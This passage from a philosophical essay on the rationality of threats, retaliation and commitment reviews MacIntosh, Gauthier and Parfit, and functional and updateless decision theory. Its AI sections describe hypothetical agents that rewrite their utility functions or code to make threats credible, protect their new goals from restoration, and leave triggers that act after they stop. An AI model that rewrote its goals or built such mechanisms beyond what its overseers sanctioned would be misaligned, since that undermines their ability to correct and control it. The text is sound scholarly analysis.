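The defender's change resembles the drug in Parfit's robbery, but the drug leaves the owner's desires alone and stops him from acting on them. The defender still reasons as well as before, and she does what she most wants to do. MacIntosh allows that she might need a pill or a hypnotist to change her desires, but he thinks her retaliation would still be a rational act because her desires would govern it, whereas a doomsday device would retaliate without any act of hers.

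MacIntosh is right if rationality requires only that the defender do what best satisfies her present preferences. But Parfit's Self-interest Theory requires her to do what is best for her. The two requirements were equivalent while her preferences matched her interests, but they may differ once she takes the pill. Retaliating could damage her life as badly as before, even though she now wants to do it. Parfit's Kate is already in this position when she overworks for the sake of her books. On the Self-interest Theory, the defender who has taken the pill could still be rationally irrational.

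One might also accuse the defender of bad faith. She used to hate the harm that retaliation does, and she has learned nothing new about it, but she has made herself want it because wanting it is useful. If she made herself believe something for money, we would call the belief irrational. MacIntosh replies that beliefs must follow the evidence, but no comparable standard applies to what we want for its own sake. Many followers of Hume would agree. But those who think that some things are worth wanting and others are not can say that she is consistent but not rational, because the pill gave her a useful but mistaken desire, just as Parfit's hypnotist gave his patient a useful false belief.

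MacIntosh argues that theories of this second kind are self-contradictory. Suppose a theory requires people always to promote some fixed good and forbids them to intend anything that would harm it. A pill could promote the good by giving someone such an intention, perhaps because the intention would deter an attack. The theory would then both require her to take the pill and forbid it. But this happens only if the theory forbids people to cause themselves to have irrational intentions. The argument therefore fails against Parfit's theory, the most important rival to MacIntosh's, which doesn't forbid this. Parfit can consistently say that she should take the pill and that it would then be irrational for her to retaliate.

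### Can someone come to want a thing because wanting it is useful?

Most people can't start wanting revenge just by deciding to, and Kavka thought his defender would need something like a programme of re-education. MacIntosh compares a change of desire to a change of belief, and doesn't claim that people choose their desires as they choose their acts. A rational person who sees good evidence for something believes it without having to make herself believe it. Similarly, when she sees that an act would get her something she wants, she normally comes to want to do it. He thinks a fully rational person's desires would also change by themselves once she saw that the change would serve the desires she already had. People like this might pity the rest of us because we can't make the promises and threats they can.

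The comparison is not very close. Evidence for a belief is a reason to think it true, and a person who comes to want a means still wants the end. The defender, by contrast, has to stop caring most about avoiding harm because doing so is the best way to avoid it. On MacIntosh's view, if the billionaire offered a fully rational person a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, she would find that she wanted to drink it. MacIntosh can say that ordinary people who don't react this way aren't fully rational, but that would convince only someone who already accepted his theory.

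MacIntosh does not need such a strong claim. Even if the defender needs a pill or years of conditioning to change her desires, changing them may still be rational. He also points out that something like this happens in childhood. Young children want mainly food, comfort and approval, and they are bad at hiding what they want. Adults hold back some rewards until they see that a child cares about fairness for its own sake, so the child gets more of what it first wanted by coming to want something else. This shows that people can acquire new basic desires because having them helps satisfy their existing ones. But the adults plan this change, and the child need not understand why it is happening.

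### Why she does not change back

After an attack, wanting to retaliate can no longer protect the defender. Vorobej used this point against Gauthier, whose defender keeps her original preferences and so has reason to drop a disposition that has failed. On MacIntosh's view, she has no such reason, because her preferences have changed. If she keeps the new ones, she will retaliate, which she now values at 5, whereas returning to the old ones would lead her not to retaliate, which she now values at only 4.

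The defender could still have a reason to change back in unusual circumstances. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who cares about her character. The paternalist prevents her from retaliating but offers to retaliate for her if she becomes peaceful. Since she now wants retaliation, she should accept and stop wanting it.

This answer to Vorobej works only if the agent's preferences change enough. If she acquired a desire for revenge that raised the value of retaliating from 0 to just 3, she would still choose restraint, which is worth 4, and challengers could predict this. Lewis made this point about adding one new desire to an otherwise unchanged set, and MacIntosh accepts it. He says she must change her whole ranking, so that after an attack she prefers retaliation all things considered.

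### Which preferences should judge the result?

If a challenger attacks and the defender retaliates, the outcome is worth 0 by the defender's original preferences and 5 by her new ones. MacIntosh judges each of the defender's choices by the preferences she has when she makes it. She changed her preferences because that was the best bet by her old ones, and she retaliates because that is best by her new ones, so she never acts against what she wants at the time. She also won't regret the change, because she now looks back on it as someone who wants to retaliate.

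MacIntosh thinks you should sometimes satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, though this may seem pointless. In what he calls the Gift Dilemma, someone will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want just as badly not to have it. If you change, you will get it and be sorry. He thinks you should still change, provided you wanted only to have the thing, whether or not you enjoyed it. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person no longer has the preference. For example, people who make wills want their families to have their money after they die, and this preference can be satisfied even though they won't be there to be pleased.

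The same distinction explains why the defender shouldn't adopt preferences just because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose she could come to value retaliation after an attack at 1,000. Her prospects would then be worth at least 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 by her new preferences, but she doesn't have those preferences yet, so this gives her no reason to change. By her current preferences, the change would be worth at most 9.0, and probably less, because she would then much rather be attacked than left alone and might start provoking challengers. Valuing retaliation at 5 avoids this problem because 5 is more than the 4 she gets from restraint and less than the 10 she gets from peace.

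Her old preferences therefore limit how she may change, but the theory allows those old preferences to be anything at all. Kavka raised a form of this worry when he refereed the 1992 paper: if a preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, nothing about the thing preferred ever justifies it, and it is hard to see why satisfying any preference should matter. MacIntosh answers that a person may just be born with her first preferences. They matter to her because she has them, and they are reasonable as long as having different ones would not satisfy them better.

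This stops the regress, but it also means that almost any preference can be rational for someone if the circumstances reward it. If a billionaire paid people to want something vile, those who cared most about money should come to want it. MacIntosh accepts that a good person could rationally become immoral in desperate circumstances. He thinks it would be unfair to call her a monster, since people would also have condemned her for doing nothing to prevent the attack. That defence doesn't cover someone who became immoral for money.

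### An artificial agent that changes its goals

A computer program might be able to change its goals by rewriting the code that represents them, without pills or re-education. MacIntosh briefly considered machines that follow programmed rules and have no preferences. He thought his argument would still apply to them, because a machine might follow its original rules better on the whole by reordering them.

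Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Its utility function assigns a value to each outcome and so represents what it is trying to achieve. They argue that it might change this function when it meets three conditions:

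- It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is essentially MacIntosh's principle. In their example, Alice can be nice or mean to the system. It would like to promise her a reward for being nice, or threaten to punish her for being mean, but she knows that once she has acted, carrying out either would only use up resources. If the system visibly assigns a large loss of utility to breaking its word, she can believe both the promise and the threat. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had suggested in 2008 that a system might deter attacks by adding a term for revenge to its utility function.

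Miller and colleagues point out that an agent with the power to change itself could find it harder to make its word credible through its reputation instead. If it can break a promise and then win back people's trust by rewriting its utility function, it has less to lose by breaking the promise, so people have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

Their conclusion seems to conflict with a well-known argument that an intelligent system would protect its goals. Suppose that a system wants as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to thumbtacks. It will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, so it will normally decide against it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and can also choose what utility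 function or policy it will have next. They compare three ways in which it might value the future:

- If it values future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time, it should switch to one that gives everything the highest possible score. This agent would make the mistake of adopting the preference worth 1,000.
- If it uses its present utility function but ignores how a change would affect its later choices, it may change itself carelessly, because it sees no cost in doing so.
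- If it uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would act, it will not make a change that leads it to act worse by that function.

The third result is a theorem about an agent that starts with the best policy by its present utility function. It also assumes that the agent attaches no value to changes in itself, and that these changes affect the rest of the world only through its ordinary actions. This last assumption excludes deterrence. If challengers respond only to what the defender does and not to changes in what she wants, they will attack with probability 0.6 whether or not she changes. Coming to want retaliation would then be worth only 4.0 by her present preferences, as it is when nobody notices the change, and she should keep the preferences she has. If challengers can see the change and attack with probability 0.1, it is worth 9.0, and by the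 same method of valuing the future she should change.

So the two results are compatible. In both, the agent judges a change to its goals by its current utility function and takes into account how it will act afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to abandon its goals as long as nobody reacts to the change itself. Miller and colleagues describe how other agents can give it a reason by treating it better if it has different goals.

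But other agents may not act in its interests. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip maximizer that realises blackmailers could force it to change its utility function for the worse by threatening to destroy enough paperclips. It protects itself by adding an enormous loss of utility for ever giving in to blackmail, which makes it much like Parfit's threat-ignorer. Later it searches its code for any hidden mechanism that might restore its original goals, because it now has new goals to protect.

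The story ends with thousands of such systems competing to survive. Each gains a small advantage whenever it gives up a little more of its original goal to influence the others, and in the end they all want almost the same things. The system that began by caring only about paperclips now gives them very little weight. This could happen even if each change was an improvement according to the preferences the system held just before making it. MacIntosh's principle lets an agent change again whenever its newest preferences favour doing so, so a series of rational changes may serve the original preferences badly. An agent that foresaw this would have reason to choose a first change that resisted later ones, if it could.

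## Decision theories that choose whole policies

The remedies considered so far all require the defender to change herself, by taking a drug, giving herself a useful belief or acquiring a taste for revenge. Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent would need none of this. Whenever she had to act, she would work out which policy was best to have and do what it required.

Edward McClennen defended an early version of this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He considered plans that a person will later be tempted to drop. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what she will want to do at each later point and discarding any plan she would not carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she treats each act as part of the plan, not as a fresh choice.

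A sophisticated defender foresees that she would not retaliate, so she stays at 6.4, while a resolute one could have 9.0. McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that it benefits the agent both when she plans and when she acts. Gauthier's farmer can see such a benefit at both times, but a defender whose threat has failed can see none in retaliating. This defence is therefore a much stronger argument for keeping useful promises than for carrying out failed threats.

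### Updateless and functional decision theory

Two later theories drop the requirement that the policy still look advantageous when the agent has to act. Both come from people thinking about how to design artificial agents.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places. If a predictor runs a copy to predict what the AI will do, the copy returns the same output as the original. So the algorithm should choose its output by considering the effects of that output everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside the predictor.

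This became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's first version chose an output for the input at hand, and he later revised it to choose a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised procedure, which in words is this:

1. List every policy, meaning every way of assigning an output to each input the agent might receive.
2. For each policy, estimate how likely each course of events would be if the agent had it, using the beliefs the agent held before it received any input.
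3. Calculate the expected utility of each policy and select the highest.
4. When an input arrives, look up the output that the selected policy assigns to it, and return that.

An ordinary agent who sees an attack raises its probability to 1 before comparing her options. An updateless agent doesn't do this in the second step. She can still respond to what she sees, because a policy may assign different acts to different observations.

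Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If his predictions are accurate, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing is worth $100. So the agent pays on heads, although it can see how the coin landed and will get nothing in return. The defender is in a similar position after an attack, because her policy was a good bet and she has to carry out her threat only when it has failed to deter.

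Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach similar results in a different way. In causal decision theory, an agent considers what each available act would cause and holds everything else fixed. Their agent instead considers which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction of what someone will decide matches her decision, although the decision comes later and does not cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

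Their agent decides as follows:

1. She forms a model of the world that includes a variable for what her decision procedure outputs, given what she has observed.
2. For each option, she supposes that the procedure outputs it. She then adjusts everything that depends on that output, including other people's earlier predictions, and leaves the rest alone.
3. She calculates the expected utility of each supposed world and takes the option that goes with the best one.

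Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, but they think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Both versions give the same answer about the defender.

### What the defender does after an attack

Suppose a challenger has just attacked. The defender considers what her procedure should output when someone attacks her. A policy of retaliating is worth 9.0 and a policy of never retaliating is worth 6.4, so she retaliates and gets 0. She knows that letting the attack go would get her 4, and she has no taste for revenge. But she doesn't decide by comparing 4 with 0, because that comparison leaves out how her policy affects the chance of an attack.

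She also needed no bond, drug or re-education to prepare her, and she need not have thought about deterrence before. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". She can choose among more than two policies. If she could recognise the challengers whom nothing would have deterred, she would spare them, because that policy is worth 9.2.

This holds only if the challenger's choice depends on a prediction of her policy. If challengers attacked just as often whatever her policy was, she would not retaliate.

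A correlation between her policy and the attacks is not enough either. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Suppose that challengers rarely attack Scottish defenders because Scots have usually retaliated. If one Scot's decision procedure gave a different output, she would still be Scottish, and challengers would be just as reluctant to attack her. So it seems she should not retaliate if attacked.

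MacAskill thinks that most real predictions are like this and that the theory therefore loses much of its point. At the least, it applies to fewer cases of deterrence than one might expect. The theory fits best when challengers understand how the defender decides, as they might if she were a program whose code they could read.

### A causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself

A causal decision theorist doesn't retaliate after an attack, since by then retaliating causes only harm. But if it can rewrite its code before challengers read the code and decide whether to attack, it will make itself an agent that retaliates, because the rewrite causes the probability of attack to fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

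The new code will treat challengers differently depending on when they read the agent's code. Suppose that half of them read the old code before the rewrite and based their predictions on it. Nothing the agent does now can cause those predictions to change, so a disposition to retaliate against these challengers could only do harm. The best code by the agent's present standard therefore retaliates only against challengers who read it after the rewrite. This is so even if the early readers could work out in advance what the agent would write. If they did, they would attack as freely as before, and the agent would expect 0.5 × 9.0 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 7.7. A functional decision theorist would retaliate against both groups and expect 9.0, because both sets of predictions depend on its decision procedure.

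Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave a further $1,000 behind. The rewritten agent leaves the $1,000 if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but takes it if she examined only its predecessor. The article describes such an agent as giving the moment of rewriting "magical significance".

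The timing matters in the same way when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that someone who can change the agent's code after the copying should make it defect, because the change won't affect the copy, but someone writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they object to causal decision theory because its followers would replace it as soon as they could. Parfit rejected this kind of objection when he defended self-effacing theories. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply in cases where a predictor reads the agent before it can change its decision theory, because the causal theorist then does worse even after making the best change it can find.

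### Refusing threats

The same reasoning can produce something close to Parfit's threat-ignorer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

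A causal decision theorist who receives the blackmail letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this and so sends the letter. A functional decision theorist considers what would happen if her decision procedure output a refusal. The blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and would not have started the program. Her policy is therefore to refuse, and she receives no letter.

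She may refuse even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. The victim therefore refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that refusing will lose her $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11 percent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. So she isn't a threat-ignorer in the full sense, because her policy depends on how often mistaken threats reach her.

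Larger demands make refusal easier to justify. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher threatens to release a virus unless an AI that trades stocks pays $100 million. The virus would cost each of them $150 million. If an AI willing to pay could always expect a demand, refusing would be the better policy as long as fewer than two thirds of refusers received a demand by mistake.

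Parfit agreed that it was rational for the man with the coconut to become a threat-ignorer. A policy theorist adds that if the policy was worth the small risk of death, it was also rational for him to keep the coconut.

### Making threats

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how to resist extortion, but not whether to practise it. Their procedure has no special rule against threats, however. A defender who follows it retaliates because challengers respond to a prediction that she will. By the same reasoning, a functional decision theorist should be willing to carry out threats for profit if her victims can predict this and will usually give in. Causal decision theorists are suitable victims, since they pay once the blackmailer's program is running.

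A threatener gains nothing by threatening someone whose policy is to refuse. The outcome is less clear when two functional decision theorists meet and each can predict the other. Each would prefer a policy of standing firm if the other would respond by giving way. Functional decision theory needs a model of which choices depend on which, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they don't know how to construct one in general. Their theory therefore doesn't settle who should give way, so commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself first, remain possible.

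### Where this differs from Gauthier

On Gauthier's first view, retaliating is rational because it was rational to adopt the disposition to retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to something in advance, it should be rational to behave predictably as if one had. But their procedure evaluates the act directly when the agent has to choose, taking into account predictions that other people have already made. The act therefore doesn't have to inherit its rationality from an earlier disposition, and the defender doesn't need to have adopted a disposition or made a commitment beforehand.

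This lets them answer Vorobej's point that a defender should choose her disposition again after an attack. A functional decision theorist repeats her original calculation and gets 9.0 and 6.4 again, so she has no reason to change. But she must calculate as if the attack might not have happened, even though she knows it has.

Gauthier's second view implies the opposite, because retaliating would leave the defender worse off than if she had made no threat. The two views differ most over apocalyptic threats. When retaliation would leave her with −100 but only one challenger in a hundred would attack, the policy of retaliating is worth 8.9. A functional decision theorist would carry out the threat if attacked and accept the −100, whereas Gauthier came to think that no rational agent could sincerely make such a threat.

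Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of their theory, but their view of failed threats is closer to the one Gauthier gave up in that paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz instead compares the theory to *Morals by Agreement*, which is the better comparison for the defender's case.

### Does the theory confuse a good disposition with a good act?

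Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. He imagines that you can escape ruin by making one payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is very reliable but not perfect. You will never face this situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You might have avoided the blackmail by being someone who refuses, but, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this won't persuade Yudkowsky and Soares and that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

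Schwarz also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among defenders who have been attacked, those who don't retaliate get 4 and those who do get 0. Among all defenders, attacked or not, retaliators average 9.0 and the others 6.4. Schwarz prefers to compare how people do in the same situation, however they got there. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the effect of a person's policy on which situations she faces. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is over which bears on the rationality of an act. The second looks odd as a test of retaliating, because all of the 9.0 comes from cases in which the defender never retaliates.

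Some defenders of the theory reply that the first comparison concerns impossible situations, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a letter to anyone who would refuse. This may be right about perfect predictors, but Schwarz's blackmailer makes mistakes, and so do the challengers who attack the defender one time in ten.

A more interesting reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that you may be a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer is considering in order to predict what the real one will do. In that case, your refusal can still prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Dxu's reply has some force if challengers predict the defender by running a detailed simulation of her that could not tell it was a simulation, but none if they merely read her code or reason about her character.

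MacAskill presses the objection with an extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that you should take the left-hand box and burn, because a policy of taking it almost always saves $100. He thinks any plausible theory must let you choose the better outcome when you know for certain what each act will cause.

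In a comment on the post, Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replies that the story itself includes other ways things could have gone. He thinks we should judge a policy by its results across all of them, weighted by how probable each was before the agent saw anything. By that standard, taking the left box is better unless avoiding the death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But MacAskill rejects that standard, and Demski's argument assumes it.

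Another commenter points out that the case is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, you could have a policy of taking the left box when it looks empty and the right box when you see a bomb. This policy saves both the $100 and your life. The defender can't use this kind of policy, because challengers have to predict what she will do when someone attacks her.

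MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of which decision procedure is best to have. In his view, causal decision theory answers the first question, and their case for functional decision theory mostly concerns the second. He adds that the best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings, since it would be better not to be a functional decision theorist if people burned them at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this case is unfair because it punishes people for how they decide rather than for what they would do, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

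MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to both the disposition and the act. On this view, the defender should become someone who retaliates, but she should not retaliate. This is essentially Parfit's position, though MacAskill dislikes the name "rational irrationality" because it suggests to him that the same thing is both rational and irrational, when the disposition is rational and the act is not. Schwarz makes a suggestion similar to MacIntosh's. Someone who wanted to build an agent that resists blackmail could give it a strong sense of pride, and it would then refuse to pay even if it followed causal decision theory.

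The theory also has a technical problem. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good account of how to reason from one. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign where ours displays none. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means there. If the same doubt applies to the challenger's model of the defender, it may be unclear whether his prediction depends on her procedure, and so whether she should retaliate.

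In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published in June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated the charge that the theory is both underspecified and implausible. He holds that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One commenter replied that this wins the argument by definition.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post of July 2026, calls the debate an impasse and proposes a way out. It recommends the same acts as before, but explains them by something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory. This makes the recommendations easier to understand and brings them closer to McClennen's resolute choice again. It also revives the question Levy and MacIntosh asked about promises to oneself. If the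 defender cares about cooperating with her past self, the payoffs should already include that preference. If she doesn't, she still needs a reason to give up 4 for a plan that has failed.

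## When an AI agent rewrites its policy, has it formed an intention or built a device?

A doomsday device retaliates after an attack without any further decision by the defender, so she doesn't need a reason to give up 4 for a plan that has failed. An AI agent that rewrites its own policy to retaliate may be in the same position, or it may be more like a person who has made a resolution and still has to decide whether to keep it. Critics can call the retaliation irrational only if the agent does it, so they need to know which kind of change the agent has made.

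### Five things a commitment might be

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh looks for an account of commitment on which Gauthier could be right that retaliating is rational. He considers five things the defender might have done when she committed herself:

- **Acquired a desire and a belief.** She wants to do something of a certain kind and believes that retaliating would be of that kind. But what she wants is to keep harm to a minimum, and she believes that retaliating would add to it.
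- **Made a promise to herself.** She doesn't care about keeping such promises, so this one would neither move her nor deter anybody.
- **Given herself a conclusive reason.** She treats the fact that she resolved to retaliate as enough to justify retaliating. After an attack, treating it this way can only do harm, so she has a conclusive reason to stop.
- **Refused to reconsider.** She has made up her mind and will not think about it again. But after an attack she has every reason to think again.
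- **Installed a mechanism in her brain.** She has a reflex or habit that works like a dead man's switch and produces the behaviour whatever she then prefers.

MacIntosh argues that even if the defender has come to believe she has a conclusive reason to carry out her threat, this may show only that she had reason to acquire the belief, as Parfit's patient had reason to pay the hypnotist. He also finds it odd to call an intention a reason, since people usually form an intention because they think they already have conclusive reasons to act, and the intention does not add another. A defender who refused to reconsider because she had deadened herself to every argument for restraint would be acting in what he calls a "non-rational daze", even if it had been rational to enter it.

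The mechanism avoids these objections because it doesn't need the defender's approval when it operates. (MacIntosh's own solution, that she should change what she wants, avoids them too, but it gives up Gauthier's assumption that her preferences stay the same.)

### Why it can be rational to build the machine

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer that would set off enough bombs to destroy all human life if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. He did not recommend building this "Doomsday Machine", partly because nobody could control it.

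MacIntosh argues that it can be rational to acquire such a machine even though nobody wants it to go off. Thinking otherwise confuses how bad it would be for the machine to go off with how good a bet it is to have it. If challengers know our defender has a device that will retaliate, having it is worth 9.0 to her, compared with 6.4 without it. She can think the retaliation would be pointless and still approve of the bet.

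She can also intend to build the device without the difficulty that Kavka found in intending to retaliate. MacIntosh imagines that the billionaire in the toxin puzzle pays you for drinking the toxin now, not for intending to drink it tomorrow. You could then easily intend to drink it, because drinking it would get you the money. Pressing the button that arms a doomsday device is like drinking the toxin now, because the act itself lowers the chance of an attack.

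MacIntosh infers that arranging for retaliation and retaliating are different acts. If they were the same, anyone who could rationally do one could rationally do the other, yet the defender can rationally arm the device but not retaliate. She can leave the retaliation to a machine, as Kavka's strategists did. If a disposition is a mechanism, she can also put the machine in her own head, where it will use her body to retaliate.

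This makes it rational to acquire the disposition, but Gauthier also thought that after the attack, the defender freely and rationally chooses to retaliate.

### The dilemma about revoking a disposition

MacIntosh had already raised this difficulty in *Two Gauthiers?*, where he discusses the constrained maximizer, who cooperates even when she would gain by defecting. Once her partner has done his part, she should drop her disposition and defect if she can, because having it no longer benefits her. If she can't drop it, it makes her cooperate whatever she now prefers, and MacIntosh concludes that she isn't cooperating voluntarily. Likewise, if the defender can revoke her disposition to retaliate after an attack, it is no longer rational to act on it, and if she can't, she doesn't act on it voluntarily.

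MacIntosh grants that the agent had good reason to make the disposition permanent, but she can be glad of it beforehand and still resent it when she has to act on it. He also notices that Gauthier describes the disposition as explaining her cooperative choices, which suggests that it causes them without making them rational.

The philosopher Richmond Campbell argued that, because defecting would still benefit the agent more, cooperation is rational only if the disposition leaves the agent unable to defect. MacIntosh objects in *Libertarian Agency and Rational Morality* (1988) that if a disposition forces an agent to cooperate, the agent is not acting at all, and so is not acting rationally.

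In *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, Mintoff (2000) replies to the dilemma with an account of rational intention on which a person can constrain herself both rationally and voluntarily. His later paper on how intentions make actions rational describes a kind of decision, which he calls "revocably resolute", that would fit this reply. Someone who decides this way sticks to her intention as long as she has no reason to reconsider, but she can reconsider if she finds that she made a mistake or that circumstances have changed. An irrevocable decision would lead to the same act but leave her unable to correct an error.

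The defender could drop her intention, but that does not show that she should. This seems a good answer to MacIntosh in ordinary cases. People keep appointments they could cancel, and nobody thinks the option to cancel makes it irrational to turn up. It is less clear that this answer works for a failed threat, because MacIntosh can say that the attack itself gives the defender a reason to reconsider. Mintoff would have to say that the attack gives the defender no such reason, because she allowed for it when she decided.

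Mintoff concedes that an irrevocable decision would be more useful in the toxin puzzle, where you could foresee revoking an ordinary one. He denies that this shows rational people can make irrevocable decisions. It would also be useful if all our beliefs were true, but rationality doesn't guarantee that. In an earlier paper, however, Mintoff (1996) drew on Michael Bratman's theory of intention to argue that it can be rational to act on a rational intention, despite the doubts that deterrence and the toxin puzzle raise.

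### What intentions do

Bratman's theory starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they settle some questions in advance. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that once someone has an intention, it is rational for her to resist reopening the matter. Often she relies on habit instead of deliberating about whether to reopen it.

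Mintoff uses an example of Bratman's. A driver has equally good reasons to take either of two highways to San Francisco, and he settles the question by arbitrarily deciding on the 101. At the next junction he turns right because that is the way to the 101, and his intention and the route are enough to explain the turn. He can still change his mind if he learns something relevant.

An intention therefore controls what a person does when the time comes, persists unless she has reason to reconsider, and gives her a basis for further plans. Mintoff uses these roles to criticise Howard Sobel's suggestion that people might be able to make irrevocable decisions. Sobel says a woman who wants to be sure she won't answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove, or do the same sort of thing "all in her head". Mintoff replies that mental handcuffs would not be an intention. A woman in handcuffs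 may want above all to open the door and struggle to reach it. If she realises she has made a terrible mistake, she can't do anything about it. And she doesn't plan how to avoid opening the door.

We can derive four tests from this discussion for an agent that has changed itself so that it will retaliate:

1. Can the agent revoke the change?
2. Would it respond to relevant news, such as the news that an alarm was false?
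3. Does the change guide its other plans?
4. When it retaliates, does the act express its own judgement about what to do?

The questions about revoking, news and planning come from Bratman's account, and the question about judgement comes from MacIntosh's complaint that a mechanism would bypass the agent's preferences. An agent that passes all four tests has an intention, and something that fails all four is a device. Some cases pass only some of the tests. For example, a device with good sensors might ignore most false alarms, but nobody could persuade it not to retaliate by giving a reason its builder had not foreseen.

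Responding to news is worth something to the defender, whatever we call the change. Suppose that her device goes off by mistake in a proportion *f* of the encounters in which nobody attacks, that this also leaves her with 0, and that these mistakes don't affect how often challengers attack. The device is then worth 0.9 × (1 − *f*) × 10 = 9 − 9*f*. If *f* is 0.05, it is worth 8.55, and it remains better than having no device until *f* reaches about 0.29.

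False alarms matter much more when the threat is apocalyptic. If retaliating leaves her with −100, and challengers attack only one time in a hundred, her expected payoff with the device is 8.9 − 108.9*f*, where *f* is the share of peaceful encounters that set off a false alarm. A false alarm rate of 2.3 percent would cancel her gain from the device.

### Four ways for an agent to change itself

Developers have already built AI systems that change themselves, though not to make threats. In September 2025, Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models keep notes in files and read them in later sessions. The same year, researchers at MIT described SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training examples and then updates its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, repeatedly rewrites the code of a programming agent and tests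 the new versions on programming tasks. A trigger separate from the agent needs no new technology, since an ordinary program can run after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

The table applies the four tests to an agent that used each of these methods to commit itself to retaliating.

| Design | Can the agent revoke it? | Does it respond to a false alarm? | Does it guide other plans? | Does the act express its judgement? | Verdict |
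|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resolution in notes that it will reread | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it accepts the resolution | Yes | An intention, if it is sincere |
| Retraining that makes it want retaliation | Perhaps, but it has no wish to | Yes, if it wants to punish real attackers | Yes | Yes, by its new preferences | A new desire, which leads to an intention |
| A procedure that treats past resolutions as binding | Only in the light of unforeseen news | Yes | Yes | Yes, though critics will call the judgement mistaken | An intention |
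| A separate trigger | No | Only as well as its sensors allow | Only as a fact to plan around | No | A device |

### A resolution in its notes

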